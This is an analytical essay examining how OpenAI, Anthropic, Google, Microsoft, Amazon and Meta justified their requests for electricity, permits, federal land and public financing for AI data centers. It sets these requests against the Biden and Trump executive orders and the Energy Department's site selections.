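On its own, this would be an argument for stopping early, because the third gain is no larger than the first but takes a hundred times as much additional power. OpenAI's case for ever larger data centers therefore depends on a second claim, that the benefits to society grow much faster than intelligence does. If each gain makes AI ten times as valuable, its value grows as fast as the power it uses. Lehane went further and called the growth in value "super-exponential", meaning that each gain multiplies the value by more than the previous one did. If that's right, even the 90 GW could be worth it. Lehane introduced this claim with the words "We believe" and offered no evidence for it.

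The logarithm has better support, but that support doesn't fully establish Lehane's claim about intelligence. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate computation and data to a model's error in predicting text, and these have held over a very wide range. But predicting text is not the same as intelligence, which has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether a tenfold increase in resources always adds the same amount of it. Those resources also include data, which new power plants don't supply.

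The table also leaves out efficiency, which makes an enormous difference. If developers get more out of each unit of power every year, then

growth in power per gain = 10 ÷ (yearly improvement in efficiency)^(years between gains).

The Institute for Progress estimates that better algorithms bring a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a developer that wants one tenfold gain a year has to increase its power by a factor of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, each time. Starting from 0.1 GW, it would need 0.33 GW after one year and 1.1 GW after two. A developer that wants one gain every two years needs only 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1, times as much power for each, so it would make the same two gains in four years with 0.12 GW. Better chips would reduce both figures.

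The patient developer ends up with the same model using about a ninth of the power. On these assumptions, a developer needs gigawatts mostly to finish sooner. This would be a good way to connect an AGI timeline to electricity, but OpenAI didn't make the argument. It would have had to say how many gains separate current AI from AGI and how soon it wanted each one.

OpenAI's own efficiency figure is even higher. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the price per token (a short piece of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If the electricity required fell tenfold a year, a developer could make one gain a year with no additional power. Electricity use probably falls more slowly, because prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips. Lehane's figure is about using models rather than training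 them.

He answered that lower prices lead to much more use. That's plausible, but OpenAI's numbers don't establish it for electricity. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT messages were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. If the cost of each answer falls tenfold in that year, the total cost falls by more than two thirds. Demand for power keeps rising only if people move to models that do much more computation per answer, or put AI to new uses, such as programs that run for hours.

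### The electron gap

In September 2025 OpenAI made a simpler argument for electricity. It wrote in *Electrons Are Destiny* that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and that it had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none. OpenAI called this difference the "electron gap". A month later Lehane (2025) made the gap the center of his letter to OSTP, which also said that the United States had added only 51 GW. Anthropic had made a similar comparison in July.

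By these figures China added 8.4 times as much capacity as the United States. But these too are nameplate figures, mostly for solar and wind in China's case. China's National Energy Administration counted about 277 GW of new solar and 80 GW of new wind, which leaves about 72 GW of other plants, mostly coal and gas. A rough conversion assumes that Chinese solar farms average 15% of their nameplate capacity, wind farms 25% and the other plants 50%:

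277 × 0.15 + 80 × 0.25 + 72 × 0.5 ≈ 98 GW of average output.

If the new American capacity produces a quarter of its maximum output on average, as an American solar farm does, 51 GW of capacity would produce an average of about 13 GW. That may be too high, since the 51 GW seems to include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any.

Converting capacity to average output cuts China's 429 GW by more than three quarters, but China still added seven or eight times as much as the United States. The conversion matters more for OpenAI's other comparison, that China added the equivalent of a third of the US grid in a year. Measured by average output, China added about a fifth of the electricity Americans use.

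The gap looks smaller by another measure OpenAI gave. Citing the International Energy Agency, it wrote that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth in electricity in 2024 and the United States for 12%. That's a ratio of a little over four, about half the ratio for capacity. In the October letter, Lehane instead attached the 12% to the 51 GW of capacity the United States added. But 51 GW can't be 12% of the world's new capacity, because the world total would then be 425 GW, less than the 429 GW China added alone. The two figures may have been mixed up because 51 is also about 12% of 429.

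A shortage of chips also limits how much these power plants can help China with AI, because extra electricity can't produce better models without enough chips to use it. OpenAI's blueprint listed chips alongside energy, and American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers.

### The target of 100 GW a year

To close the gap, Lehane asked OSTP to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024 and less than a quarter of the 429 GW China added. If China kept adding that much, meeting the target would only narrow the gap from 378 GW a year to 329 GW. Lehane didn't compare additions per person, which would have justified the target better. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at 100 GW a year the United States would add roughly as much per person as China did.

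Lehane gave no calculation for the target. Five years at this rate would add 500 GW, five times OpenAI's highest estimate of what AI might require by 2030. Most of the new capacity would therefore have to serve other customers or replace old plants. Lehane also didn't specify the kind of plant. On average, 100 GW of American solar panels produces about 25 GW, and 100 GW of nuclear reactors about 90 GW, so meeting the target could add very different amounts of electricity depending on what was built.

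A shortage of skilled workers may limit construction as much as permits do. An analysis that OpenAI commissioned found that its plans for the next five years would require about 20% of the existing workforce in skilled trades, such as specialized electricians and mechanics. Building 100 GW of power plants every year would require many of the same electricians. Lehane presented the demand for labor as an opportunity for workers, which it is, and asked for federal money for training.

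Equipment is another bottleneck. Lehane wrote that buyers often wait more than two years for critical components. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* points out that China dominates nearly every part of the supply chain for an electricity-based economy, from mining to grid equipment. An American building boom could therefore make the United States more dependent on China, at least at first. This helps explain why Lehane asked in the letter for both less regulation of power plants and subsidies for the factories that supply them.

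### How often the documents mention AGI

| Document | Date | Mentions of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, comment to the NTIA | November 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, first infrastructure blueprint | November 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, economic blueprint, updated edition | February 2025 | None |
| Lehane, submission on the AI Action Plan | March 2025 | Four, all in the covering letter |
| Park, submission to the Department of Energy | May 2025 | None |
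| OpenAI, *Electrons Are Destiny* | September 2025 | None |
| Lehane, letter to OSTP | October 2025 | Two, both in the company's mission statement |

The economic case appeared in these documents before AGI did, so it didn't displace AGI. The March submission is the exception, but its infrastructure section doesn't mention AGI and opens with the waiting investment funds. In a blog post on the same day, OpenAI (2025) repeated a sentence from the covering letter about people's freedom to benefit from AGI, but changed "AGI" to "AI as it advances".

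Counting uses of the term "AGI" understates how much OpenAI promised. Several of the documents refer to an "Intelligence Age" or repeat Altman's prediction that AI will help our children do things we can't. These phrases suggest something like AGI, but they have no date, definition or power requirement, so they can't support a particular number of gigawatts.

The economic claims had grown by October, when Lehane predicted that an initial $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could boost GDP growth by upwards of 5% over a three-year period (5% of US GDP is about $1.5 trillion a year). He attributed the estimate to an internal analysis and didn't explain the method.

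OpenAI also adapted its examples to the administration in office. In November 2024 it told the Biden administration that AI investment would lead to a grid powered by renewables like wind and solar. In May 2025, under President Trump, who dislikes wind turbines, Park described the AI Economic Zones as a way to build small nuclear reactors and solar arrays and did not mention wind farms.

Leading with the economy makes sense because an official who doesn't believe in AGI may still want 40,000 jobs in Ohio, and those jobs don't depend on when AGI arrives. But jobs don't justify the hurry, since they are as welcome in 2035 as in 2030, and building hospitals or railways also creates them. OpenAI justified the deadline by citing competition with China.

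### Requests for public money

OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that $175 billion of private money was waiting to be invested in AI projects, but also that private markets alone might not be enough to pay for the infrastructure. Investors may have the money and still consider the projects too risky. OpenAI wanted the government to take on some of that risk.

The government can do this in several ways, which bankers call credit enhancement. In an offtake agreement, it promises in advance to buy a project's output, such as electricity or computing power, so lenders know there will be revenue. In a loan guarantee, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. If a guarantee lowers the interest rate on a developer's $10 billion loan from 9% to 6%, the developer saves $300 million a year. The government pays nothing unless the project fails, in which case taxpayers could owe up to $10 billion.

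OpenAI asked for this kind of help for a year before it became controversial. In November 2024 it proposed "Government backstops" for expensive energy projects, through commitments to buy energy and other ways of reducing credit risk. Its January 2025 economic blueprint included "Federal backstops". In March Lehane supported government offtake and guarantees, a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits and loans, all of which he said the Trump administration had already proposed as solutions.

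The May submission had the most detailed plan. Park asked the Department of Energy for quick, low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and cost-sharing agreements. He also suggested an "AI Supercomputer loan facility", which would combine money from several federal agencies and programs into one pool of senior debt, which borrowers repay before other debt. The facility was meant to help "newer entrants", and OpenAI fits that description compared with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In September OpenAI called for loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips on a large scale, which would assure chip factories of customers.

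In the October letter Lehane made three main requests:

- An expansion of the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to cover their suppliers, grid components, AI servers and AI data centers.
- Grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, partly to counter Chinese subsidies in materials such as copper, aluminum and electrical steel.
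- A strategic reserve of copper, aluminum, processed rare earths and raw materials for chips, modeled on the national oil reserve.

The tax credit could have been worth the most to OpenAI. Congress had raised it in July 2025 from 25% to 35% of a chip factory's qualifying costs. If data centers had received the same rate and all of Stargate's $500 billion had qualified, the credit would have been $175 billion. Much of the spending might not have qualified, but even a fraction of that sum would be a very large subsidy for one company.

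### The backstop dispute and the government's answer

On 5 November 2025, nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal backstop could make it cheaper for the company to borrow for chips and let it borrow more against the same equipment. After an outcry, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that her use of the word "backstop" had muddied the point.

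David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, answered on X the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major companies developing frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said the loan guarantees it had discussed were for building chip factories in the United States.

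Altman's distinction fits the October letter, which asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers. The letter also asked for a tax credit that would have covered data centers, but a tax credit isn't a guarantee. The distinction doesn't fit the earlier documents, because Park had asked for loans and purchase guarantees for AI supercomputer hubs, and in September OpenAI had wanted guarantees for the companies buying chips. OpenAI may have changed its mind by November. Friar's word is less likely to have been a slip, because the company had already used it twice as the name of a proposal.

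Sacks was talking about a bailout, which rescues a company after it gets into trouble, whereas a guarantee is promised in advance. But his reason applies to both. If another American developer can take over, the country doesn't need to protect any one of them, and a competitor could buy a bankrupt company's data centers. The race with China is a reason to want a strong American industry, but it doesn't by itself justify insuring OpenAI's lenders.

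The government did grant some of OpenAI's requests. Park had asked for full and immediate tax deductions for equipment, and for deductions for research costs. Congress restored both in the tax law of July 2025, but business groups had wanted them for years, so the law is poor evidence of OpenAI's influence. Lehane acknowledged in October that the administration had invested in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and was working on a $1 billion reserve of critical minerals. In February 2026 President Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve of about $12 billion.

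Federal loans for electricity also continued. Less than two weeks after Sacks ruled out a bailout, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years.

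## What other large AI companies asked for

Microsoft, which will buy the power from the restarted Three Mile Island reactor, also asked the government for faster permits in its comment on the AI Action Plan, as did Google and Amazon in theirs. None of the three is on record as giving a date for AGI as the reason.

### Google

Google sent its comment on 13 March 2025, the same day as OpenAI. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) lists energy as its first recommendation. Google called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term.

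Google wrote that the computation required for training had historically doubled every six months, or quadrupled each year, and that inference would grow by orders of magnitude. It cited a forecast that the power demand of AI data centers would rise by nearly 40 GW worldwide between 2024 and 2026. Like Lehane, Google admitted that AI was becoming more efficient but expected wider use to outweigh this. Google, too, argued that growth in computation would require more electricity, but it relied on a trend already under way and did not predict what AI would be able to do by a certain year.

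Google took the 40 GW figure from the SemiAnalysis article, which was then exactly a year old and which Anthropic cited four months later. If the United States accounted for a little under half of the increase, in line with its share of data-center power, it would add almost 20 GW in two years. Google presented the 40 GW as a forecast and didn't ask for a national target.

Google asked for permitting and transmission reform, better planning of the electricity system, closer links between regional grids, and training for the building trades. It also asked for federal and state "tools for de-risking investments" in advanced power plants and in equipment that gets more out of the existing grid. This overlaps with OpenAI's request for guarantees, although Google didn't name a specific tool.

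Google's comment mentioned AGI once, on page 10 of 12, where it gave "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" as a reason for the government to develop security standards with the industry and to test the most capable models for dangers to national security. It gave growing demand, not AGI, as the reason to build power plants.

On 30 April Google published a separate energy paper, *Powering a New Era of American Innovation*. According to The Washington Times (2025), Google asked the federal government to "accelerate nuclear permitting" and create a domestic supply of nuclear fuel. Converge Digest's *Google calls for clean energy reform and small nuclear reactors* adds that Google wanted faster construction of transmission lines and support for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. Google again cited competitiveness as its reason. But no company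 was running a small modular reactor commercially in the United States in 2025, and OpenAI told the Department of Energy that new kinds of nuclear plants could come later. A company that expected 2026 and 2027 to be the decisive years would have little reason to put reactors near the top of its list, so Google's list better fits a company that expects to keep buying more electricity well into the 2030s.

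New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure* reports that Google later called for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the grid, named after the president who started the interstate highways. Google also argued that data centers can lower everyone's electricity costs by sharing the grid's fixed costs. For example, if a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. If new data centers use another 2.5 TWh, that falls to 8 cents. This works only if the data centers pay enough to cover any new lines and plants they require, and Google limited its claim to growth that is "properly structured".

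### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft asked for simpler federal permits for data centers and energy projects, and for a stronger grid and supply chains, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that Microsoft also wanted more American factories for grid components and AI hardware. The company argued that the country had to stay at the forefront of AI, and said that Microsoft was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure that year.

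Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee on 8 May that the economy was relying on 50-year-old infrastructure that couldn't meet the growing demand for electricity, according to written testimony quoted in Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). He attributed that growth to AI, the return of manufacturing to the United States, and the switch to electricity for things that used to run on other fuels. The last two don't depend on AI.

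Smith also told the senators that the worst permitting problem was the federal wetlands permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers administers. He said companies can get state and local permits in under a year, while the wetlands permit can take up to two years, S&P Global reported. Anthropic was worried about state and local zoning, and both companies may be right, because Smith was talking about electricity infrastructure and Anthropic about data centers. Their complaints still lead to different remedies, because building on federal land avoids local zoning but does not remove the need for a federal wetlands permit.

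Amazon's requests were narrower. PYMNTS reports that Amazon wanted the government to streamline nuclear projects and transmission upgrades to keep the United States competitive. On its website, Amazon also asks for faster permitting of transmission lines and attributes rising energy demand to advanced manufacturing, transportation and AI.

The accounts by Axios and PYMNTS don't mention AGI in connection with Microsoft or Amazon, or give a gigawatt figure for either. These summaries may have omitted such details, but PYMNTS did report Anthropic's 50 GW figure and its forecast that AI might rival Nobel laureates as early as late 2026, so it would probably have reported a similar forecast from Amazon or Microsoft.

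### Meta, Nvidia and xAI

According to PYMNTS, Meta's comment mainly asked the government not to restrict openly released AI models, to use them in its own agencies, to confirm that training on public data is legal, and to prevent a patchwork of state laws. None of these requests concerns energy, though such a short summary could easily have left out a request for permits.

Three months before the deadline for comments, Meta's *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024) invited developers to propose between 1 and 4 GW of new American nuclear capacity. In January 2026, the company announced nuclear projects of up to 6.6 GW (Meta, 2026). It described data centers as essential to America's global leadership in AI, and said the projects would support jobs building and running power plants. Meta was announcing a purchase, but other companies had given the White House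 much the same reasons for changing the law.

Meta's comment also suggests that companies came up with some of their reasons after they had decided what to request. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, based on a reading of the platforms' comments, says that OpenAI and Meta both used the rise of DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before anyone had heard of the company.

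Axios and PYMNTS didn't include Nvidia or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in their roundups, though either company may still have filed a comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly for more energy at the summit where President Trump presented his AI plans. PC Gamer's *You're going to need more electricity than any human beings ever* quotes him as saying, "You can't reshore manufacturing without energy," and he said the same of AI as a new industry. Nvidia has an obvious interest in more power, because customers who can't get it have less use for its chips. Its newest chips draw up to 1,200 watts each, so every additional gigawatt can supply more than 800,000 of them, before counting cooling and other equipment.

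### The requests side by side

| Company | Permits | Grid | Power supply | Gigawatts | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Federal, state and local reform | Transmission reform, closer regional links | Less risk for investors in advanced plants; nuclear permits and fuel | Nearly 40 worldwide, 2024–2026 (forecast) | AI competition, growing demand |
| Microsoft | Faster federal permits for data centers and energy projects | Modern grid, American-made components | No separate request reported | None reported | American lead in AI, aging infrastructure |
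| Amazon | Simpler rules for nuclear plants and transmission | Transmission upgrades | Nuclear power | None reported | Competitiveness, economic growth |
| Meta | None reported | None reported | Bought its own | 1–4 sought in 2024, up to 6.6 announced in 2026 | American lead in AI, jobs |
| Anthropic | Faster NEPA reviews, use of federal land | Federal partnerships on transmission, compulsory connections if necessary | Faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear; loans for makers of turbines | 50 for AI, by 2027 and later by 2028 | Powerful AI, competition with China, security of models |
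| OpenAI | Special zones with exemptions from NEPA | National transmission program | Purchase commitments, loans and guarantees | 100 a year for the whole country | China's 2030 target, jobs; AGI in one covering letter |

The most widely shared reason was American leadership in AI, which the government had already made a goal. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance", and Google quoted those words in the second paragraph of its comment. The government had also suggested energy as a topic, as the Edison Electric Institute (2025), which represents electric utilities, noted in its comment. Companies could therefore reply that they needed more power plants without believing anything about AGI.

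Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have asked for a national target in gigawatts. They also asked for the most unusual legal tools in the table, such as compulsory grid connections and special zones.

### What the other 10,000 comments asked for

IFP, the think tank whose estimates Anthropic used, built a searchable database of all the comments within days of their release. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) explains that the think tank used AI to extract the recommendations and sort each into one or more of 20 topics.

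About 93% of the comments came from individuals, and most were a few words of complaint. Around 95% of them concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP therefore focused on 721 comments from organizations and found 4,784 recommendations in them. It tagged 1,129 of these, nearly a quarter, as infrastructure.

That number overstates the interest in electricity, because IFP's infrastructure topic also includes chip factories, robotics and computing time for universities. But the common requests within it are very close to those of OpenAI and Anthropic:

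- faster permits for AI energy projects, using powers such as the Defense Production Act;
- leases of federal land for data centers and their power plants;
- fewer and shorter NEPA reviews, with more categorical exclusions;
- faster grid connections, and federal powers to build high-voltage lines.

So the unusual tools in the table weren't unique to two companies. Like OpenAI, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed special zones for data centers, according to Just Security. *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the final plan went further on data-center permits than the commenters had suggested. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's comment or with the hundreds of infrastructure recommendations in IFP's database.

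IFP didn't categorize the reasons organizations gave, so its database can show how many wanted shorter environmental reviews, but not how many wanted them because they expected AGI. IFP's post also gives no error rate for the data extraction, so the counts are approximate.

In a larger project, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence cited in comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, mass mailings and supplementary files. They used a language model to find every citation and checked its performance against about 100 documents they had annotated themselves.

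The study found that, for comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society organizations cited 2.3 times as many. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, mostly to websites. Google's energy passage fits this pattern, since its only footnote is to the SemiAnalysis article. About half of the business comments cited the commenter's own work, as did a similar share of comments from other groups, so OpenAI's use of internal analyses was not unusual. The study doesn't separate energy from other AI topics, so companies may have documented their claims about electricity better or worse than these figures suggest.

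### Whether the request needed a date

Google asked for faster permits and more transmission lines without saying when AGI would arrive. Judging by published accounts, Microsoft and Amazon did the same. Google evidently took AGI seriously, since it recommended tests for it, but it didn't use AGI to argue for more electricity.

But the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is limited, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power to other businesses and had been building data centers for that purpose for many years. Amazon says it has invested more than $156 billion in data-center infrastructure since 2011, four years before OpenAI existed. Power Magazine reports that Microsoft has recovered about 800 MW of unused power from its existing data centers since 2019, at least five times what the largest training runs drew in 2025. The magazine also traces Microsoft's current energy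 agenda, including its promise to press for faster permits and grid connections, to priorities it set in 2022.

A company of that size can justify a request for power by pointing to its customers. Microsoft had 5 GW of data centers at the start of 2024, so growth of 20% a year would require another gigawatt in the first year even if AI stopped improving. Anthropic had no comparable fleet, and it told the government that one training run would need 5 GW, more than 30 times as much as any training run of the time. It had to give officials a reason to expect such an increase, and the obvious one was a forecast of rapid progress. A date for AGI may therefore have been unnecessary for Google but important for Anthropic.

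The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that doesn't run data centers, also wanted special zones. So a commercial need for power can't be the only reason to propose them without giving a date for AGI. The think tank shared the general aim of keeping America ahead in AI, and that aim seems to have been reason enough.

The expected date of AGI makes a bigger difference to how much power the government should plan for and how soon. Google wanted permitting reform as soon as possible, but its argument would still hold if the reform took until 2030. Anthropic's 2027 target left developers less than a year to get permits.

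## Permits and federal land

Anthropic's revised target of 2028 gave developers only a little more time than its March target. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic estimated that a frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. Developers need most approvals before construction can start, so Anthropic concluded that they had to get those approvals by 2026. It proposed using federal land to get them faster.

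### How 2028 becomes 2026

The calculation runs backward from the target:

latest date for permits = date of operation − construction time

"By 2028" could mean by 1 January 2028 or by the end of that year. To open a data center by the earlier deadline, an 18-month build must start by July 2026 and a 24-month build by January 2026. The later deadline allows each to start a year later. Anthropic needed something close to the earlier deadline because it planned a training run during 2028, and training takes months.

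On the earlier reading, developers had 6 to 12 months left for approvals when Anthropic published its report in July 2025. Anthropic counted six main types of permit, covering land use and environmental review at the federal, state and local levels. The data center, power plants and transmission lines each need separate permits, so a project could face up to 18 sets of approvals. A delay in any one can hold up the rest. Anthropic wrote that construction permits in China typically take three to six months, but it didn't want the United States to copy China, where many officials skirt environmental reviews.

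Equipment was also a problem. American manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers can take about three years to deliver, so a developer who ordered them in July 2025 might have received them in mid-2028. It was already too late to order that equipment in time, and permitting reform couldn't change that. Anthropic assumes in its schedule that supply problems don't cause significant delays.

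### Trading zoning for NEPA

Anthropic proposed that the Defense and Energy Departments lease some of their land to AI developers, who would go through a federal environmental review under NEPA instead of state and local zoning. Anthropic considered this a very good trade because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power to speed up county zoning decisions.

The trade is worse for a developer on private land who needs no federal permit or money. Such a project may not need a NEPA review at all, so moving to federal land would add one. The lease is worthwhile only if local zoning is slow and the federal review is quick. OpenAI was less sure than Anthropic that federal land would save time. In its May 2025 response to the Energy Department's questions about federal land, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would have to study the eventual terms before deciding whether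 public land would speed up its work.

Anthropic suggested three main ways to shorten the NEPA review:

- **Assess data centers as a class.** In a "programmatic" review, an agency studies the general environmental effects of data centers before choosing any sites. Once it has a site, it only has to study what is particular to that place, such as a rare species.
- **Use categorical exclusions.** Agencies can exempt some types of project from detailed review, and a 2023 law lets them borrow one another's exclusions. The Air Force has a broad one for projects similar to others that it has found to have insignificant effects in a similar setting.
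- **Reuse old studies.** The Navy studied a proposed data center at a California air station in 2024. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West, has studied solar development across more than 30 million acres.

The first and third of these save time without lowering the standard of review, if the old studies fit the new project. Exclusions are harder to apply to a giant data center, because they're meant for projects that normally have no significant effect on the environment. A 5 GW campus with its own gas plants would be hard to describe that way. Anthropic mostly proposed exclusions for parts of a project, such as fiber-optic cables and geothermal plants.

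Anthropic also suggested that the government could use the national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act if necessary. The laws on wetlands and historic sites may have no such exemption for AI, so Anthropic advised choosing locations where those permits wouldn't take long.

### The notional schedule

In an appendix, Anthropic set out target dates for each part of a project on federal land:

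| | Developers chosen | Main reviews finished | Construction finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | December 2025 | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Solar farms and storage | December 2025 | June 2026 | January 2028 |
| Transmission lines | December 2025 | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Gas plants | December 2025 | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | December 2025 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

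Anthropic called these targets "notional" and wrote that they were not forecasts. It also assumed that the government would adopt Anthropic's proposals and pick good sites.

The gas and geothermal plants would be ready most of a year after the data centers, and the gas date doesn't include the wait for turbines. Only solar farms would be finished in time. But a data center drawing a steady 5 GW would need about 20 GW of panels, many times the size of any American solar farm, so in practice the early 2028 date also depended on getting a lot of power from the grid.

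This is why Anthropic preferred the West, where a data center on a military base could draw power from solar farms on nearby BLM land. The government had already done much of the environmental work for those farms.

### Biden's order came first

Most of this plan was already federal policy before either company wrote to OSTP. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, by 28 February and to choose developers by 30 June. Agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by 31 December 2027.

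Biden also ordered a programmatic review of data centers, new categorical exclusions and a search for BLM land where developers could generate power for the sites. He told the Army Corps of Engineers to work out how its nationwide wetlands permits could help data centers and to create new permits where appropriate. A nationwide permit approves a class of projects in advance, so a developer who meets its conditions doesn't need an individual permit.

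Anthropic proposed all of these measures again in July. Its schedule called for choosing developers and finishing the reviews six months later than Biden's, but opening the data centers at most a few months later, because it allowed about 20 months for construction instead of 24.

These remedies therefore can't have come from the OSTP submissions. They may have come from earlier lobbying, since OpenAI had pitched giant data centers to the Biden White House in September 2024. But by July 2025 Anthropic was asking for much of what the government had already ordered, so the government may well have influenced the company rather than the other way around.

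Biden attached many conditions. Developers had to bring enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour, pay the full cost of any grid upgrades, and agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating their models. His order covered "frontier" data centers, which it defined by their ability to produce a model at or near the state of the art, with no minimum size in megawatts. This definition fits the companies' argument well because the standard rises as models improve, but officials would have to judge a data center's capability before it was built.

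### The Energy Department's call for ideas

The new administration at first kept Biden's timetable. On 3 April 2025 the Department of Energy announced 16 possible locations in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country for Data Center* (2025). Most were national laboratories, and some were former uranium plants. The department aimed to start construction by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, according to the accompanying *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025).

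Those dates match Biden's almost exactly, although the department cited only President Trump's order of 23 January. Answers were due on 7 May, 30 days after publication, which left less than eight months to read them, hold a competition, sign leases, finish the environmental reviews and start building. Anthropic had allowed about a year for the same steps, which was already optimistic.

The department was considering long leases or easements under which developers would pay for construction and any grid upgrades. It also expected developers to comply with state and local electricity rules, so a federal lease would exempt a project from local zoning but not from regulation by the state utility commission.

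In its answer, OpenAI asked for programmatic reviews, categorical exclusions, emergency exemptions, more permitting staff and "shot clocks", which are fixed time limits for each step of a review. It wanted these both on and off public land, which suggests that federal sites weren't its main interest. The company was already building its first Stargate campus on private land in Abilene, Texas.

### What Trump kept and dropped

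The permitting chapter of the AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, contains most of the same remedies. The White House recommended new categorical exclusions for data centers, federal land for data centers and their power plants, and lighter regulation under the clean air and clean water laws. It also recommended exploring the need for a nationwide wetlands permit, and using AI to speed up environmental reviews. The chapter sets no date for data centers to start operating. On the day the plan came out, Anthropic applauded the administration's commitment to faster permits.

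President Trump also signed Executive Order 14318 that day. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next* (2025), the order was one of three related to AI. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a trade press article, describes the order as directly implementing the plan's infrastructure chapter.

Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) revoked Biden's order, including its 2027 target, and set no new target. Its only deadlines are for paperwork. Agencies had 10 days to list their useful exclusions, and the Army had 180 days, until 19 January 2026, to decide whether data centers need their own nationwide permit.

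| | Anthropic, July 2025 | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases on federal land | Yes | Yes, with deadlines | Yes, without deadlines |
| NEPA review of data centers as a class | Yes | Yes | No |
| New categorical exclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nationwide wetlands permit | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | Study of whether to create one |
| Data centers covered | Mainly gigawatt-scale training sites | Able to train a frontier model | More than 100 MW for AI |
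| Start of operation | 2028 | End of 2027 | None |

Trump's size threshold is low by the companies' standards. A data center for training or inference counts if it needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI, a fiftieth of Anthropic's 5 GW. Projects can also qualify if their sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if they protect national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates them. These alternatives hardly matter for data centers, since any that meet the basic definition already qualify by size, but they do matter for related projects such as transmission lines and chip factories.

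Trump ordered one review of a whole class of projects, under the Endangered Species Act. It covers common construction work at the federal sites over the next ten years. That period suits a long building program, but it is unrelated to Anthropic's expectation that the AI race would reach a critical point in 2027 or 2028.

Trump told Commerce to launch a financial support program for developers, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. OpenAI had asked for nearly all of these, and Trump authorized them more than three months before Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. Trump also told agencies to presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA review. A $10 billion data center could therefore get a $4.9 billion federal loan without a review if nothing else about the project required one.

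The order also covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning power available on demand. It doesn't name solar panels. Anthropic had asked the government not to favor some power sources over others, and solar was the only source on Anthropic's schedule that would be ready when the data centers were.

### From sixteen sites to a few projects

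The day after Trump signed the order, the Department of Energy chose four of its 16 locations to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It hoped to select the developers by the end of 2025, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*.

The department adopted Anthropic's idea of leasing federal land, but only one of its four sites, Idaho's, is in the West. Developers at the other three can't use one of the main permitting shortcuts, BLM's solar studies, because those cover only western land.

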